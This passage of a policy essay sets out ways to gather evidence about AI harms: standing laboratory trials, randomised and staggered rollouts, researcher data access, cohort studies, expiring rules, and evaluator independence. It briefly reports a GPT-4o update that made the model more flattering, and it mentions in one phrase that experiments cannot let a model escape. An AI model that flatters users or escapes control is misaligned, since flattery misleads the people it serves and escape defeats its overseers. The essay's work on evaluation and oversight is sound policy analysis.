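One remedy is to keep the experiment running and test new models as they come out. Doctors did something similar with Britain's RECOVERY trial, which tested several Covid-19 treatments under one standing protocol. It enrolled its first patients in March 2020 and showed by mid-June that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, reduced deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third. A permanent laboratory programme could likewise recruit new beginners every few months, test the latest models and publish early results. Regulators would then have a trend across models, which is more useful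 for judging the next one than a single result. Laboratory time and supervision are expensive, but they cost little compared with training a frontier model, and the evidence would not depend on members of the public being harmed.

### Randomised and staggered rollouts

Experiments can also measure the effects of ordinary use. AI companies already give different versions to random groups of users, as OpenAI did before releasing the update that made GPT-4o more flattering, but they usually measure satisfaction and return visits. A regulator could require a company that makes a major change to withhold it from a random group for a few months, then compare that group with other users on outcomes such as sleep, debt or hospital treatment, using data from people who agree to share it.

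If a harm normally affects one person in 1,000 over six months and a new feature raises this by a fifth, researchers would need about 430,000 people in each group to detect the rise reliably. This is far beyond most academic studies, but it is only about 0.05% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, so withholding the feature from the comparison group would cost OpenAI very little. If half the people offered the feature ignored it, the average effect would be half as large and the study would need almost four times as many people. Obtaining consent and linking participants' answers to medical or financial records would be the difficult part.

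To measure effects that spread from users to non-users, such as changes in hiring, researchers need to compare whole places. They could introduce a system to randomly chosen towns first, as Crépon and colleagues did with job-search assistance. Even an unplanned order can help if some places get the system later than others. Facebook opened to American colleges one after another from 2004. In *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022), Braghieri, Levy and Makarin compared changes in students' mental health at colleges that had just received Facebook with changes at colleges still waiting, and found that Facebook had made students' mental health worse. Their study appeared about 18 years after the rollout began. Researchers could have made the comparison much earlier, since a national survey had been asking students about their health throughout, but nobody had set out to do it.

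Staggered rollouts have already produced evidence about AI at work. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) used the gradual introduction of an assistant to about 5,000 customer-service agents to estimate that it raised their productivity by about 15%. The method needs a comparison group without access to similar technology, but people in a town still waiting for one company's chatbot can use a competitor's. Staggered rollouts therefore work best for new kinds of product, for systems that employers or public services install, and where competitors agree to follow the same order.

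### Researchers and long-running studies

Outside researchers can ask questions that neither companies nor regulators have thought of. The European Union's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request internal data from the largest online platforms and search engines to study risks to society. A similar right for AI services would bring out some of the evidence that companies don't disclose on their own, but it would need a way to check that the data are complete. In 2021 Facebook admitted that a dataset it had given researchers left out about half of its American users, an error the researchers had no way to see.

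Some researchers need only permission to test a product, not internal data. According to National Law Review, the California Report criticised companies for discouraging safety research by implicitly threatening to ban independent researchers, and suggested a "safe harbor" to protect them. Outsiders may expose weaknesses before the company has fixed them, so such schemes usually require researchers to report a flaw privately first.

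Cohort studies, which follow the same people for years, are the best way to study loneliness, learning and careers. A study started now would miss the years before ChatGPT, but several existing studies cover them. One of these, the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development Study, recruited nearly 12,000 American children aged nine and ten between 2016 and 2018 and has followed them since. Adding detailed questions about chatbots to studies like this is much cheaper than starting a new one. The answers would not prove that chatbots caused any changes, because children choose how much to use them, but researchers could see whether the heavy users were lonelier before they started.

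### Temporary rules

A rule that expires lets a government act on weaker evidence, since a mistake lasts only until the review. Under American drug law, officials can place a new substance under the strictest controls for two years, with one possible extension, while they study it. In 2018 they did this for the whole family of chemicals related to fentanyl, a powerful opioid. Congress then extended the controls several times and made them permanent in 2025. A review date does not guarantee a review, especially if ending a rule looks riskier for politicians than keeping it.

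What happens to a rule by default at its deadline matters as much as the date. If a rule on AI lapses unless the government proves harm, a developer gains by withholding its data until then. If the rule continues unless somebody shows that it is unnecessary, the developer has a reason to produce evidence, but a poor rule is more likely to survive. A government could reduce that risk by stating at the start which measurements would end the rule. According to The Decoder, Anthropic suggests a milder version for its own proposed law, in which officials would review the criteria for which developers it covers at least once a year.

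### Objections and replies

Privacy is a serious objection to any proposal that gives more people access to users' conversations. Anthropic's agreement with METR protects users by excluding customer data, but this also prevents the evaluators with the best access from studying real misuse. Researchers could instead send their questions to the company, which would answer them from its logs and share only totals, with an auditor checking the calculation.

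Companies fear that evaluators will leak trade secrets, since the same organisation may work for several rivals. METR keeps its team at Anthropic apart from its other staff, including those who work with Anthropic on other projects, according to Clubic. The fear has some basis. METR has disclosed that attackers stole one of its keys to public AI models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. Reuters reports that some information companies consider crucial intellectual property is also relevant to a model's risks. Keeping that information secret withholds evidence about those risks, and an official with a duty of confidentiality is better placed than the company to decide how much to withhold.

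These proposals would mainly burden a few rich companies. Lehane wants federal safety requirements to apply only to the handful of laboratories that build the most capable systems. That answers the complaint about small firms, but the requirements would not cover an application company whose chatbot harms its users, or a weaker model that causes harm because so many people use it.

Capture, in which the people who check an industry come to depend on it, is harder to prevent. At a California Senate hearing, METR staff member Rif Saurous said that evaluators are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories, CalMatters reported. People also move between the two sides. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led the California Report and helped write the Carnegie guidance, is now Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, and another of the guidance's writers works for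 Transluce, one of OpenAI's four evaluators. This is a reason to design the system so that it does not depend on anyone's goodwill, though it does not show that the two writers' advice was wrong.

Changing how auditors are chosen and paid can make their reports more truthful. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and these auditors often reported levels just below the legal limit when the true levels were higher. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues randomly placed some factories in a system that assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and sometimes checked their work with a second measurement. Auditors in this system reported more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution. For AI, California's panel suggested that the state might assign evaluators,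 and Anthropic has proposed rating and assigning them to prevent "evaluator shopping". Pollution is much easier to measure twice than an AI system's intentions, but paying auditors from a common fund would work the same way in both industries.

The other reforms could fail if enforcement is weak. The Institute for Security and Technology examined a proposed federal framework that would require the government's AI testing centre to evaluate models before release. The centre could not block a release, and developers could go ahead if it missed its deadline. If five models arrived at once and the centre had three teams, each needing the full period to test one model, two models would reach the public untested. A missed deadline could instead extend the wait, but then understaffing would delay useful products. It would be better to pay for enough staff, perhaps with fees that the government collects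 from developers and allocates.

### What remains out of reach

None of these proposals covers open-weight models well. Evaluators can examine the models before release, and experiments can measure what they make possible, but nobody can monitor a copy on a private computer, and a state cannot inspect a foreign developer that does no business within its borders.

A six-month randomised rollout can show how AI affects people over six months, but an effect that appears only after ten years of use will still take ten years to confirm. A small staggered rollout also cannot show what happens when almost every firm uses the same agents.

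Experiments also cannot reproduce the most dangerous situations, so researchers have to infer the real risk from substitutes. They can ask beginners to perform harmless versions of laboratory tasks, but they cannot ethically recruit skilled terrorists or let a model escape to see what it does.

Better evidence also does not oblige anyone to act. In June 2000 the FDA received a randomised trial showing more heart attacks among patients on Vioxx, but the drug stayed on sale for another four years.
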